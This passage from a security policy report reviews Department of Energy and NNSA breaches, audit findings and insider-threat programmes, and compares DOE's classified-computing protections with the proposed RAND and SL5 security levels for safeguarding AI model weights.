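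In October, CSO Online reported that one of the victims was NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's summary of the report, *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, dates the intrusion to August, while ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates the exploitation to 18 July. Microsoft attributed the wider campaign to groups based in China, but CSO Online thought Russian criminals might have attacked the plant.

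### An operation disclosed in 2026

In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY, and listed the Department of Energy among the organisations whose computers had been breached. The group's tools searched for vulnerable devices and routed traffic through hijacked ones to hide the origin of attacks, according to TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*.

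The list of victims names the department as a whole, so the intruders could have been in a laboratory, a headquarters office or another part of the department. It does not show whether they reached an AI system or a Genesis Mission platform. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* dates the start of the operation to 2018, so the public may have learned of the DOE intrusion up to eight years after it happened.

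### How far outsiders can check

| Incident | Officials' account of classified material | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Missing drives, 2000 | Involved, but no evidence of espionage | An independent review, which could not trace the drives |
| Drug raid, 2006 | Copied from classified computers | Court papers, penalty notices and a partly censored inspector general's report |
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Sensitive networks reported secure | Accounts by the laboratory's own staff |
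| SolarWinds, 2020 | Business networks only | Official statements and anonymous officials |
| SharePoint, 2025 | None known to be compromised | The same |
| Chinese operation, disclosed 2026 | Not specified in the list of victims | Unsealed court documents, mostly about the hackers' tools |

The best-documented cases are also the ones where officials admitted losing classified information. A prosecution or penalty forces the government to publish details, and an intrusion by a foreign hacker usually leads to neither. DOE's assurances about its classified networks are plausible because those networks have no internet connection. But "no known compromise" a few days after an attack means only that investigators have not found one yet.

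### What a list of incidents can show

The known incidents are a minimum, and several were discovered by luck. Police found Quintana's drive while looking for drugs. Hartman cites a 2011 study by the security company McAfee, which obtained logs from a computer that hackers had used to control their attacks. The logs showed that the hackers had been inside an unnamed DOE laboratory's network for at least three months, starting no later than July 2006.

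The department and its laboratories also disclose incidents selectively. A hacker stole the names and social security numbers of 1,502 people working for NNSA, and the department revealed this publicly only at a congressional hearing in June 2006. The energy secretary had not been fully informed until that month, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006). POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* describes a later case in which Los Alamos told headquarters only that "media" was missing, when the missing item was a hard drive. That account relies on unnamed sources.

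Baker and Hamilton thought punishment could make the problem worse because frightened employees would not report security mistakes, so they wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy on them. A laboratory that punishes every mistake may therefore have fewer on record than one that encourages employees to report them.

The laboratories' security record is hard to compare with that of AI companies because DOE faces more public scrutiny. DOE has an inspector general, an enforcement office and several congressional committees that can make it explain itself in public. For example, the enforcement office published a notice of a 2025 settlement with the contractor at the Kansas City plant over classified information that reached people without the right clearance. A private AI company has to report some breaches, particularly those involving personal data, but it could discover that an employee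 had copied a model and handle it without telling the public.

A fair comparison would also need to account for size and age. The 17 laboratories and NNSA's plants employ tens of thousands of people and have records going back decades, while most leading AI companies are much younger. The laboratories' longer list of known losses therefore does not by itself show that they are worse at protecting files. But some of the weaknesses behind those losses were basic, and the laboratories left the USB ports open for years after an order to close them.

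### Applying the routes to model weights

None of the quantities reported in these cases comes close to 2 terabytes, the size of the finished weights of a trillion-parameter model. But storage devices now hold so much more data that the same lapse could expose all of those weights.

| Route | What the thief or finder could have got then | What the same access could give today |
|---|---|---|
| Portable media | Documents and weapons data | The entire model |
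| Phishing | A few megabytes at Oak Ridge | Credentials first, then perhaps the model |
| Malicious update, as at SolarWinds | Files and email on business networks | The model, if the software had access to its storage |
| SharePoint flaw | Shared documents and machine keys | Much the same, including documents about the model |

Quintana would have needed 2,000 of her thumb drives to hold such a model. A single portable drive can now hold it, and a fast USB port copying a gigabyte per second would fill the drive in about 33 minutes. Open ports are therefore a much greater danger to weights than they were to paper archives. Encryption, which Richardson ordered in 2000, protects the data on a lost drive but not a file that an authorised user copies in readable form.

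Stealing a large model over a network takes longer, though an intruder who stays hidden can go slowly. The average speed required is:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ seconds available

Over 90 days, roughly the minimum time the hackers spent inside the unnamed laboratory, this comes to about 2 megabits per second, less than a high-definition film stream uses. The Jefferson Lab intruders were inside for five weeks but gained full control only two days before staff caught them. If they had been able to copy files for the full five weeks, they would have needed about 5 megabits per second.

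Thieves do take data on this scale. In the same week as the SharePoint attack, Check Point (2025) reported that someone had taken 1.3 terabytes from the computer company Dell, mostly synthetic or public data and system files. According to cogdef, in *Cyber Operations*, a hacker has also claimed to have taken more than 10 petabytes from a Chinese national supercomputing centre, enough for 5,000 copies of the model. This claim is poor evidence because the hacker is anonymous, and transferring that much data would take three months at a constant 10 gigabits per second.

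A phishing attack on an office computer does not by itself give access to the file system where a supercomputer keeps its checkpoints, because users also need a one-time code to log in. But an intruder with administrative control of researchers' computers, as at Jefferson Lab, could wait for one of them to log in and then use the open connection. The SharePoint attackers would have had even more difficulty obtaining a checkpoint, because researchers have no reason to keep a multi-terabyte file in a document-sharing system. They might have found documents that gave a checkpoint's location or contained passwords.

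A malicious software update could be the most efficient way to steal an unclassified model, since software for managing networks and storage often has very broad access. On a classified machine, the update would have to pass the checks on incoming files. Those checks might not catch an update like the ones SolarWinds' customers received, which came from the real supplier and gave them no reason for suspicion. Even then, the thief would need someone to carry the weights across the air gap.

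## What auditors found about cybersecurity, insiders and contractor oversight

Richardson's 1999 order on moving classified files never became permanent policy, which helps explain why Los Alamos still had open USB ports in 2006. Auditors have since found similar gaps, with other security rules from Washington reaching the laboratories late or never reaching their suppliers.

### How a rule gets from Washington to a subcontractor

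A cybersecurity rule usually starts as a general standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). DOE turns the standard into an order, and NNSA may add a directive for its own sites. Neither document binds a contractor until an official adds its requirements to the contract. The contractor then writes a plan for meeting those requirements and includes them in its subcontracts.

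DOE also expects the contractor to assess its own work and report problems. Federal staff in the local field office then check that it is following the contract. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), NNSA sets out its expectations at the start of each fiscal year and rates the contractor at the end. The rating can affect the contractor's fee, which is its profit on top of the costs the government pays.

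This gives contractors a reason to do well, but also to keep quiet about problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the department's centre for analysing insider threats was not consistently getting information from the sites. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), which describes that review, contractors withheld the information because they feared losing their contracts.

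A rule can fail to be carried out at any step. The examples below come from the two GAO studies and from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025).

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA updates its directive | The update comes late | NNSA should have reviewed its 2017 cybersecurity directive within three years, but did not replace it until September 2024 |
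| An official changes the contract | The contract omits the rule | Sandia's contract did not include DOE's 2014 order on insider threats, although those of the other seven NNSA sites did |
| The contractor applies the rule | Computers stay on the old version | In fiscal 2024, 82 of 101 systems at four sites still followed a list of protections that NIST had withdrawn in 2021 |
| The contractor checks its subcontractors | It doesn't think it has to | Three of NNSA's seven contractors said this to GAO |

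Contracts were still a problem in 2026. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), a DOE Office of Inspector General report on an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, found outdated contracts and policies, including in the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. DOE also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems, and a security team cannot protect model checkpoints on a storage system it doesn't know about. The department agreed with all 11 recommendations. The inspector general has published only a summary because the full report contains controlled information.

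NNSA also has trouble comparing its contractors' spending because each tracks costs differently. In July 2025, GAO found that 17 of 19 earlier recommendations on this subject still needed work. Several sites have blamed tight budgets for poor security, but NNSA probably cannot easily tell whether those sites spend less on security than others do.

### GAO's 2022 study of NNSA

GAO spent two and a half years comparing NNSA's cybersecurity with federal guidance. It chose six practices that any agency should have in place before it tries to protect individual systems:

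1. Assign responsibility for managing cybersecurity risk.
2. Write a strategy for managing the risk, and keep it current.
3. Do the same for policies and plans.
4. Assess risks across the whole organisation.
5. Identify protections that many systems can share, such as a central team for handling incidents.
6. Write a strategy for monitoring risks continuously.

GAO looked for these practices in three "environments". Traditional IT covers ordinary computers, cloud services and the supercomputers used in weapons design, so it would include a model like the one on Venado. Operational technology is equipment that controls physical processes, such as machine tools and building systems. Nuclear weapons IT is the electronics inside a warhead or bomb.

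In traditional IT, NNSA and all seven contractors fully carried out the fourth and fifth practices. The table shows how they did on the other four. (One contractor runs both the Pantex and Y-12 weapons plants.)

| | Responsibilities | Risk strategy | Policies and plans | Monitoring strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA itself | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Lawrence Livermore | Substantial | Full | Full | Substantial |
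| Los Alamos | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Substantial |
| Sandia | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Substantial |
| Pantex and Y-12 | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Savannah River | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Kansas City | Partial | Full | Full | Minimal |
| Nevada | Substantial | Full | Full | Minimal |

The weapons laboratories did fairly well, and some of their shortcomings were minor. All three fell short on the first practice because their plans did not describe the role of a deputy to the official who authorises computer systems. Kansas City had a bigger gap, as its plans left out four key roles and nobody there was in charge of the overall risk programme.

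None of the organizations GAO reviewed fully met its criteria for monitoring. NNSA's strategy dealt mainly with individual systems and omitted four of the seven elements that NIST recommends, including risks from suppliers. Kansas City and Nevada both monitored their systems, but neither had a proper strategy for doing so. Nevada's contractor said it did not plan to write one, then changed its mind after reading a draft of GAO's findings.

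NNSA was further behind in the other two environments, operational technology and weapons IT. It had not fully carried out any of the six practices for operational technology, of which it estimated its sites had more than 200,000 pieces. It had started this work in 2018, and three years later officials still described it as in its "inception" phase. They said they lacked the money, but they had not written the business case that agencies normally use to request it. For weapons IT, NNSA had completed one practice and started on four others. GAO did not score the contractors in these two environments because NNSA had not yet given them any guidance.

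### The subcontractors

NNSA's directive required contractors to ensure their subcontractors followed its cybersecurity rules. All seven contractors put suitable terms in their subcontracts, but their follow-up varied. The contractors at Sandia and at Pantex and Y-12 checked compliance often or were setting up a process to do so, and Livermore's contractor checked some services about once a year.

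Los Alamos, Kansas City and Nevada told GAO that their contracts did not oblige them to monitor subcontractors' security. Los Alamos did ask subcontractors for security plans and interview them about their protections. It said it could not afford to check every supplier, so it prioritized those with access to classified networks or sensitive information. Nevada said it didn't need to check, because subcontractors had to do sensitive work on the site's own computers. That would be a sensible precaution, but GAO received no documents showing that NNSA had accepted it.

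NNSA did little to correct this through the annual evaluation. In 2019 GAO reviewed 24 of DOE's and NNSA's evaluation plans and found that 21 had no explicit criteria on managing subcontractors. DOE replied that the contractor is responsible for the work even when a subcontractor does it. In March 2021 NNSA officials confirmed that they did not assess how contractors oversee subcontractors' cybersecurity. A senior official later promised that NNSA would start doing so immediately, but in January 2022 the office responsible could not say whether it had.

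At least one of these companies has been hacked. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, which worked for an NNSA contractor, led to the publication of invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. The company said it had no sign that classified information was involved.

Subcontractors affect the security of model weights because, as GAO notes, they may help install new supercomputers. At Oak Ridge, some suppliers' employees have the highest level of access to the machines. A laboratory that follows every rule could still have a checkpoint stolen through a supplier engineer's poorly protected laptop.

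### What NNSA did about it

NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations and blamed the gaps on staff shortages, competing priorities and a slow internal process for approving new directives. By October 2025, GAO had closed all nine as implemented.

| Recommendation | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| 1. Finish updating the cybersecurity directive | Issued a new version in September 2024 |
| 2. Have NNSA's own office and the contractors write complete monitoring strategies | Required this in a May 2024 plan and the new directive |
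| 3. Have them assign all the responsibilities that NIST lists | The same |
| 4. Have contractors complete their risk strategies and review them every year | The same |
| 5. Work out what operational technology security needs | Wrote a business case in February 2024 |
| 6. Write a risk strategy for weapons IT | Finished one in September 2023 |
| 7. Remind contractors that they must monitor subcontractors | Issued guidance in December 2022 and put the duty in the new directive |
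| 8. Include that monitoring in annual evaluations | Added it to the guidance behind the evaluations in December 2022 |
| 9. Require outside checks on contractors' and subcontractors' cybersecurity | Required monitoring programmes for subcontractors, which NNSA officials approve |

This is real progress, particularly on subcontractors, because contractors can no longer plausibly claim that monitoring subcontractors is not their job. But most of the evidence GAO cites for closing the recommendations is new documents. For the second, third and fourth, GAO accepted proof that NNSA had told the contractors what to do. GAO did not publish new scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kansas City now has a good monitoring strategy.

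GAO was most generous in closing the ninth recommendation. A 2022 draft of the directive would have required contractors and subcontractors to have an outside body certify their protections within two years. In the final version, as GAO describes it, NNSA's own officials approve each monitoring programme, and it is unclear whether anyone independent must check the results.

### The insider threat programme

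An insider is anyone with authorised access, which at DOE in 2022 meant more than 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor staff. DOE already had clearances, guards and counterintelligence officers when it set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014. The programme was meant to combine information held by different offices. For example, security staff might know that an employee had broken a rule, while personnel staff knew that the same employee was about to be fired.

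A national task force had set 26 minimum standards for such programmes in 2012. In May 2023, more than eight years after the programme began, GAO reported that DOE still did not fully meet seven of them:

- giving all cleared employees training on insider threats when they start and every year afterwards;
- verifying that they had taken it;
- arranging regular reviews of whether the programme followed policy and the law;
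- monitoring what users do on all classified networks;
- setting procedures for the programme's staff to obtain sensitive records, such as those of investigators;
- training those staff in privacy and civil liberties;
- sending the energy secretary an annual report, which DOE had not done since the one for 2017.

The fourth matters most for model weights because the most likely thief on a classified computer is someone with permission to be there, and monitoring can show that person copying a large file. DOE officials told GAO that they did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had. They said they could still respond on an unmonitored network if they learned of a problem some other way, but a careful insider might leave no other sign. DOE also needs someone to act on what the software finds. A monitoring program flagged Wen Ho Lee in 1993, but the warning never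 reached the people investigating him.

GAO counted about 50 findings and recommendations that four groups of reviewers had given DOE since 2015. One of the groups, from NASA, identified 18 risks and challenges in 2015, and 16 of them remained in September 2021. NASA then ended its help early because DOE was not acting on its advice. DOE officials had told the NASA team that they didn't need more written documentation because the staff already knew what to do, and that more documentation might lead to more accountability.

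### Why reviewers blamed divided responsibility

DOE had split the programme between two offices. The senior official in charge worked in the office for environment, health, safety and security. The Analysis and Referral Center, which was supposed to collect and assess reports from across the department, belonged to the counterintelligence office. The centre operated largely without the senior official's oversight, and the official could not see the cases it referred to investigators.

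Counterintelligence officers wanted to limit who knew about an investigation, and argued that the programme could do its work without their files. Limiting access makes sense for a single sensitive case, but it left the person responsible for the whole programme unable to judge how well it was working. In 2022 the Director of National Intelligence told the energy secretary that the split increased the risk from insiders and kept the programme from becoming fully operational.

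It also affected the budget. A counterintelligence official estimated that to monitor all classified and unclassified networks, the centre needed $50 million for software and equipment, and $5 million for 20 more analysts over five years. The senior official had not asked for this money because it would have gone into the other office's budget. Meanwhile, DOE was trying to cut the senior official's own budget, from $3 million to $1 million in its fiscal 2023 request, to spend the money on other security work.

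The groups that were supposed to watch for threats at each site had no dedicated funding. DOE's order required contractors to provide information but did not specify what, when or to whom. One site reported nothing directly to the centre.

Several reviewers wanted DOE to move the programme into a separate office that reported to the secretary. In February 2023 the secretary instead gave the job to a more senior person in the same office. A revised order made a larger change in December 2024, placing the centre inside the programme and making it report to the senior official. DOE had agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO had closed five by May 2026.

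| Recommendation | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Track what DOE does about reviewers' findings | Partly addressed; DOE has a plan for GAO's and the inspector general's findings and intends to track the rest |
| 2. Resume annual reports | Closed; DOE produced reports for 2022 and 2023 |
| 3. Let the senior official manage the whole programme | Closed; the 2024 order does this |
| 4. Manage insider risk across the whole department | Closed; the order gives every office and site specific duties |
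| 5. Spell out contractors' duties | Closed; the order has two detailed attachments for contractors |
| 6. Identify the resources that support the programme | Closed; the order requires each office to do this |
| 7. Assess what the programme needs and advise the secretary | Partly addressed; the order assigns the task, and GAO is waiting for the results |

DOE has therefore fixed the division of authority, at least in its rules. The two open recommendations concern whether DOE acts on advice and funds what the rules require. GAO's updates report progress on its recommendations rather than on the seven missing standards, so they do not show whether DOE now monitors all its classified networks.

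GAO treats some of these recommendations as priorities. Between June 2024 and April 2025, DOE implemented three of the 27 priority recommendations GAO had made to it across all subjects, partly by revising the insider threat order and a cybersecurity policy, according to GAO (2025). GAO added seven new ones in the meantime.

### The inspector general's yearly evaluations

GAO studied how NNSA organises its security. DOE's inspector general also tests the computers, though the yearly evaluation covers only unclassified systems, a category that includes open-science machines such as Aurora and Frontier. The fiscal 2024 evaluation, published in August 2025, covered 29 locations without naming them.

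The department had closed only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, and the inspectors made 79 new ones. At one location they found more than 120 serious weaknesses from unsupported software, on 58 of the 62 workstations they tested. At another, weaknesses from missing updates had grown from about 510 to 660 since the year before, although the inspectors tested three more servers this time. One site had file-sharing folders that let anyone on the network open sensitive directories without logging in. Another site had a system whose authorisation was last granted in 2014. The site began to renew it in fiscal 2017 but had not finished, partly because of a decision to retire the system, which was still running.

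KPMG also scored security at six sites from 1 (improvised) to 5. The White House budget office considers 4 or above effective. The scores below are the most relevant to model theft.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E | Site F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong logins for ordinary users | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong logins for administrators | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Limiting and recording what administrators do | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
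| Preventing the theft of data over the network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Detecting and analysing incidents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The sites were much better at checking who came in than at controlling what went out. No site was effective at preventing data theft or at managing administrators' accounts. The rules at Argonne and Oak Ridge have a similar imbalance, with one-time codes for logging in but few limits on where users send their files. (Neither centre was necessarily among the six.)

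The department agreed with 75 of the 79 new recommendations and said it had since closed two of the four it disputed. It cited a new cybersecurity strategy, revised orders and its participation in a federal programme that looks for weaknesses visible from the internet. It promised to keep working on logins, encryption and the recording of activity on its systems.

The results for fiscal 2025 are less detailed because much of the text is controlled. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings, 13 of them repeats, and 73 recommendations. Managers agreed with most of the findings, but managers at two locations rejected nine recommendations. In one evaluation, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) concluded that the department had done what the Cybersecurity Act required, and made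 no recommendations.

On 22 December 2025, four weeks after the order that set up the Genesis Mission, the inspector general reported that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, and needed better oversight and clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk. The lack of common rules could directly affect the mission, because its platform leaves each group of data owners to set its own access rules. In the same assessment, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that recent changes to the federal workforce might make it hard to fill critical jobs and keep specialists. Field offices need these people to judge whether contractors describe their own security accurately.

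### Passing an audit and keeping out a spy

None of these audits shows whether a capable foreign intelligence service could get in. GAO worked mainly from documents and interviews. The inspectors scanned computers and tried some methods of attack but not all, and they did not establish whether each weakness could be exploited. They chose which systems to test by judgement, so the results may not represent the whole department. The number of recommendations also depends on how much they inspect. It rose from 39 in fiscal 2023 to 79 in fiscal 2024, but the 79 include some from separate reports, one of them on an electricity supplier, so the rise does not mean that security became twice as bad.

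Good audit results would not have prevented some recent attacks. Auditors want sites to install updates promptly, but SolarWinds customers were infected by installing an update. When attackers began exploiting the SharePoint flaw in 2025, Microsoft had not yet released an update to fix it. A laboratory can also pass every audit and still employ someone willing to sell files.

Poor marks are more informative than good ones. A foreign service with a secret way into a widely used program will not want to waste it on a site with default passwords and years-old software, where methods known to any competent criminal would work. The audits are therefore fairly strong evidence that some unclassified DOE systems were open to ordinary attackers. They reveal much less about the classified machines, whose detailed test results would normally be secret.

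### Which faults come back

| Fault | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly in charge | The Rudman panel's main complaint in 1999 | The insider threat programme was split until December 2024; inspectors still wanted clearer authority over AI and cybersecurity a year later |
| Rules that don't reach the sites | The 1999 order on portable media, still not in force in 2006 | NNSA's late directive; outdated contracts in 2026 |
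| Advice that DOE accepts but doesn't follow | Reforms in 1990 and 1996 that lapsed | Most of NASA's findings from 2015 were still open in 2021 |
| Missing updates and weak access controls | Evaluations in 2016, 2017 and 2018 | Both in fiscal 2024; access controls again in fiscal 2025 |

The last row should be read with care, because DOE does repair individual faults. Defense Daily's *Inspector General Report* describes the evaluation after the one for 2016, which found that the department had dealt with 13 of 16 weaknesses. The remaining three concerned software flaws, web applications and access controls. Inspectors found lapses in the same areas a year later (Martin, 2018, *Inspector General Reviews DOE's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*), and all three appear again in the evaluation for fiscal 2024. DOE closed 77% of old recommendations in fiscal 2021, then 38%, 62% and 30%. The last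 drop came partly from three sites that asked the inspectors not to retest them because their repairs weren't finished.

The same kinds of fault probably return because each site manages its own computers, so a repair at one site doesn't fix the others. DOE has had more lasting success where a single decision was enough, such as moving the insider threat centre or telling every contractor to monitor its subcontractors. Strong logins are an exception. They required work at every site, yet by fiscal 2024 five of the six sites that KPMG scored had effective ones for their administrators.

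## How classified-computing protections compare with the levels proposed for model weights

Auditors check whether a laboratory follows DOE's rules, but knowing which attackers it could keep out is more useful for judging how safe a model's weights are. RAND (2024) defined five security levels on that basis, and other researchers have since drafted specifications for the top level that cover buildings, networks and staff. DOE already does much of what they propose on its classified computers. But it developed those protections for weapons data, and some of the gaps matter more for models.

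### RAND's five levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to stop a particular class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rough limits on attackers' people, time and money that accompany the definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
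| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | 10, or one insider | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Each one costs $10 million, far less than developing a leading model, so a laboratory holding a model that a foreign government wants probably needs at least SL4.

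To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups. Attackers can exploit software flaws, steal passwords, defeat the system that checks passwords, or bypass it. They can also attack the AI software itself, tap into networks, break into buildings, tamper with suppliers' products, or recruit people. Several of these methods have already worked against DOE. Phishing emails sent to Oak Ridge gained access by deception, and the SolarWinds attack came through a supplier. The files Wen Ho Lee left on the open network were what RAND calls a less secure copy of sensitive data.

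The experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then generally assigned the defence against a method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Probably only states could carry out eight of the 38 methods.

The levels are cumulative, so SL5 includes everything below it. These are some of the main measures that each of the top three adds.

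| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central, tightly restricted locations | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network |
| Access | Software that lets people use the weights without easily copying them; several people approve sensitive actions | Specialised hardware for every outside connection | Supervision for everyone who enters |
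| People | An insider threat programme | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Protection for staff whom a foreign state might threaten |
| Equipment | Checks on the whole supply chain | Audited hardware; confidential computing | Equipment and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |
| Testing | Expert outside attackers, who also pose as insiders | Repeated attempts to steal the weights | A search for flaws that nobody has found before |
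| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

(Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so that even the machine's administrators can't read it.)

A strong defence against one method of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. A laboratory with armed guards but no control over memory sticks is still vulnerable to someone copying data onto one.

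The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND intended the levels as rough benchmarks, not as rules an inspector could enforce. It concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

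### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on buildings, chips and other things companies would have to order years ahead. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although that doesn't commit their employers to anything.

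The draft describes a network that can link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the machines that train or run the most sensitive models. People elsewhere on the network can send a model questions but can't open its weights.

The most original measure is a hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave each second. Even if an intruder takes over every computer inside and nobody notices, the weights can leave only slowly. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, which would take more than three years to remove at 5 kilobits per second.

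Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact cap to each organisation. For a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes, the cap that would make theft take a year is:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 500,000 bits per second

That is slow for a network but ample for text. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, it would carry about 15,000 tokens a second, enough for 300 people to receive answers at once at 50 tokens a second each. The organisation could save more capacity by removing the model's reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave.

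The cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for the laboratories because AuroraGPT, at 14 gigabytes, would get out in under three days at 500,000 bits per second. A supercomputer that also runs simulations has to send out files much larger than the model, so it could not have a cap this low. To use one, DOE would have to put its most valuable models on separate machines.

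The cap would also disrupt some of the laboratories' AI research. In the Chandler project, the three weapons laboratories exchange the weights of their shared model after every round of training. Sending the 140-gigabyte version once would take almost 26 days under the cap. The draft proposes carrying encrypted drives between sites instead, but leaves open whether training across several sites would remain practical.

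The other main requirements are:

- Buildings follow the government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, with alarms, no wireless devices, and entrances where one door must close before the next opens.
- Shielded racks block the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy with the right equipment can sometimes decode. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.
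- Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter these areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two approvals.
- Enclaves run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside one.

The last rule would be hard on AI researchers, who experiment constantly. They could still run untested code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, as long as that code had no direct access to the weights.

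Some of the requirements have no good solution yet. Companies would have to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but nobody can reliably detect such material when it comes from a skilled attacker. Current AI chips also lack some of the security features the draft calls for, and manufacturers would need years to add them.

### RAND's inference centres

Running a finished model securely is easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models. The design connects strictly separated parts of the system with one-way data diodes, which some classified sites already use for incoming files. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified.

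RAND considers the technology ready to use now. This is consistent with its pessimism in 2024 because the new design has fixed software, limits connections and gives few people access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it would not suit most uses. A weapons laboratory could work within these limits more easily than a company with a billion customers.

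Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a determined major state. Nevo wants DOE or the Defense Department to build such facilities, starting with small centres that only run models. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and work with private partners, as it does at the national laboratories.

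### What DOE requires for classified computers

The Department of Energy's cybersecurity order (Department of Energy, 2024) designates all the department's classified systems as national security systems, so they must meet the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. Those requirements start from the same NIST catalogue of protections that Thiergart and colleagues use in the draft SL5 Standard, and future versions of the standard will also build on the committee's rules. The draft therefore roughly lists what Thiergart and colleagues would add to a good classified system, though many of these additions come from other classified programmes.

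DOE sets further requirements in its security orders, and each laboratory's contract determines whether the older or the newer ones apply.

Classified supercomputers stand in locked, alarmed areas on guarded sites. DOE also has a technical security programme against eavesdropping, which covers both stray signals and searches for hidden listening devices. The DOE order on technical security applies to contractors through their contracts, and department rules require those terms in any contract that involves classified information. Federal agencies generally decide on shielding case by case, after a specialist reviews the risk. A building deep inside a large guarded site may need little shielding, because a spy could not get close enough to pick up the signals.

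People who use classified computers must have the right clearance and a need to know. Some also belong to the Human Reliability Program, which involves yearly medical and psychological evaluations, supervisors' reviews, and random drug and alcohol tests. The programme is mainly for people who work with nuclear weapons or the material for them, so a supercomputer administrator who could copy every file on the machine does not automatically have to join. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Operations Management* (2024) requires security managers to coordinate with the insider threat, personnel and counterintelligence programmes, which had often failed to share information.

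DOE's rules on removable media became much stricter after 2004, when Los Alamos reported that classified disks were missing. InformationWeek's *Energy Department Bans Some Removable Storage* reports that Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham stopped all work with such media across the department. Before a site could resume, it had to train its staff, review its security, complete an inventory and put someone in charge of every item. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed. The inventories were an improvement, but they could track only the media that a laboratory knew about, and two years later Jessica Quintana used a thumb drive that was not in any inventory.

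DOE can exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts if it poses a risk, and NNSA now requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity. Each classified system undergoes independent tests before it receives authority to operate. Under an older DOE manual, now cancelled, that authority lapsed after three years. A DOE office also inspects sites and tries to break into their networks, but it does not publish the results for classified systems.

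### The comparison

The table compares the proposals for SL5 with the protections on DOE's classified machines, as inferred from DOE's published rules and past practice. The verdicts are the author's. Individual systems may have extra protections that DOE keeps secret.

| Protection | Proposed for SL5 | DOE's classified systems | Does DOE measure up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Sealed, alarmed rooms with double-door entrances | Alarmed areas on sites with armed guards | Meets; the armed guards exceed it |
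| Stray signals | Shielded rooms and racks | Shielding where a review calls for it | Often falls short |
| Outside connections | None | None | Meets |
| Internal separation | Weights in enclaves, apart from most users and software | One network links several sites and serves many purposes | Falls short |
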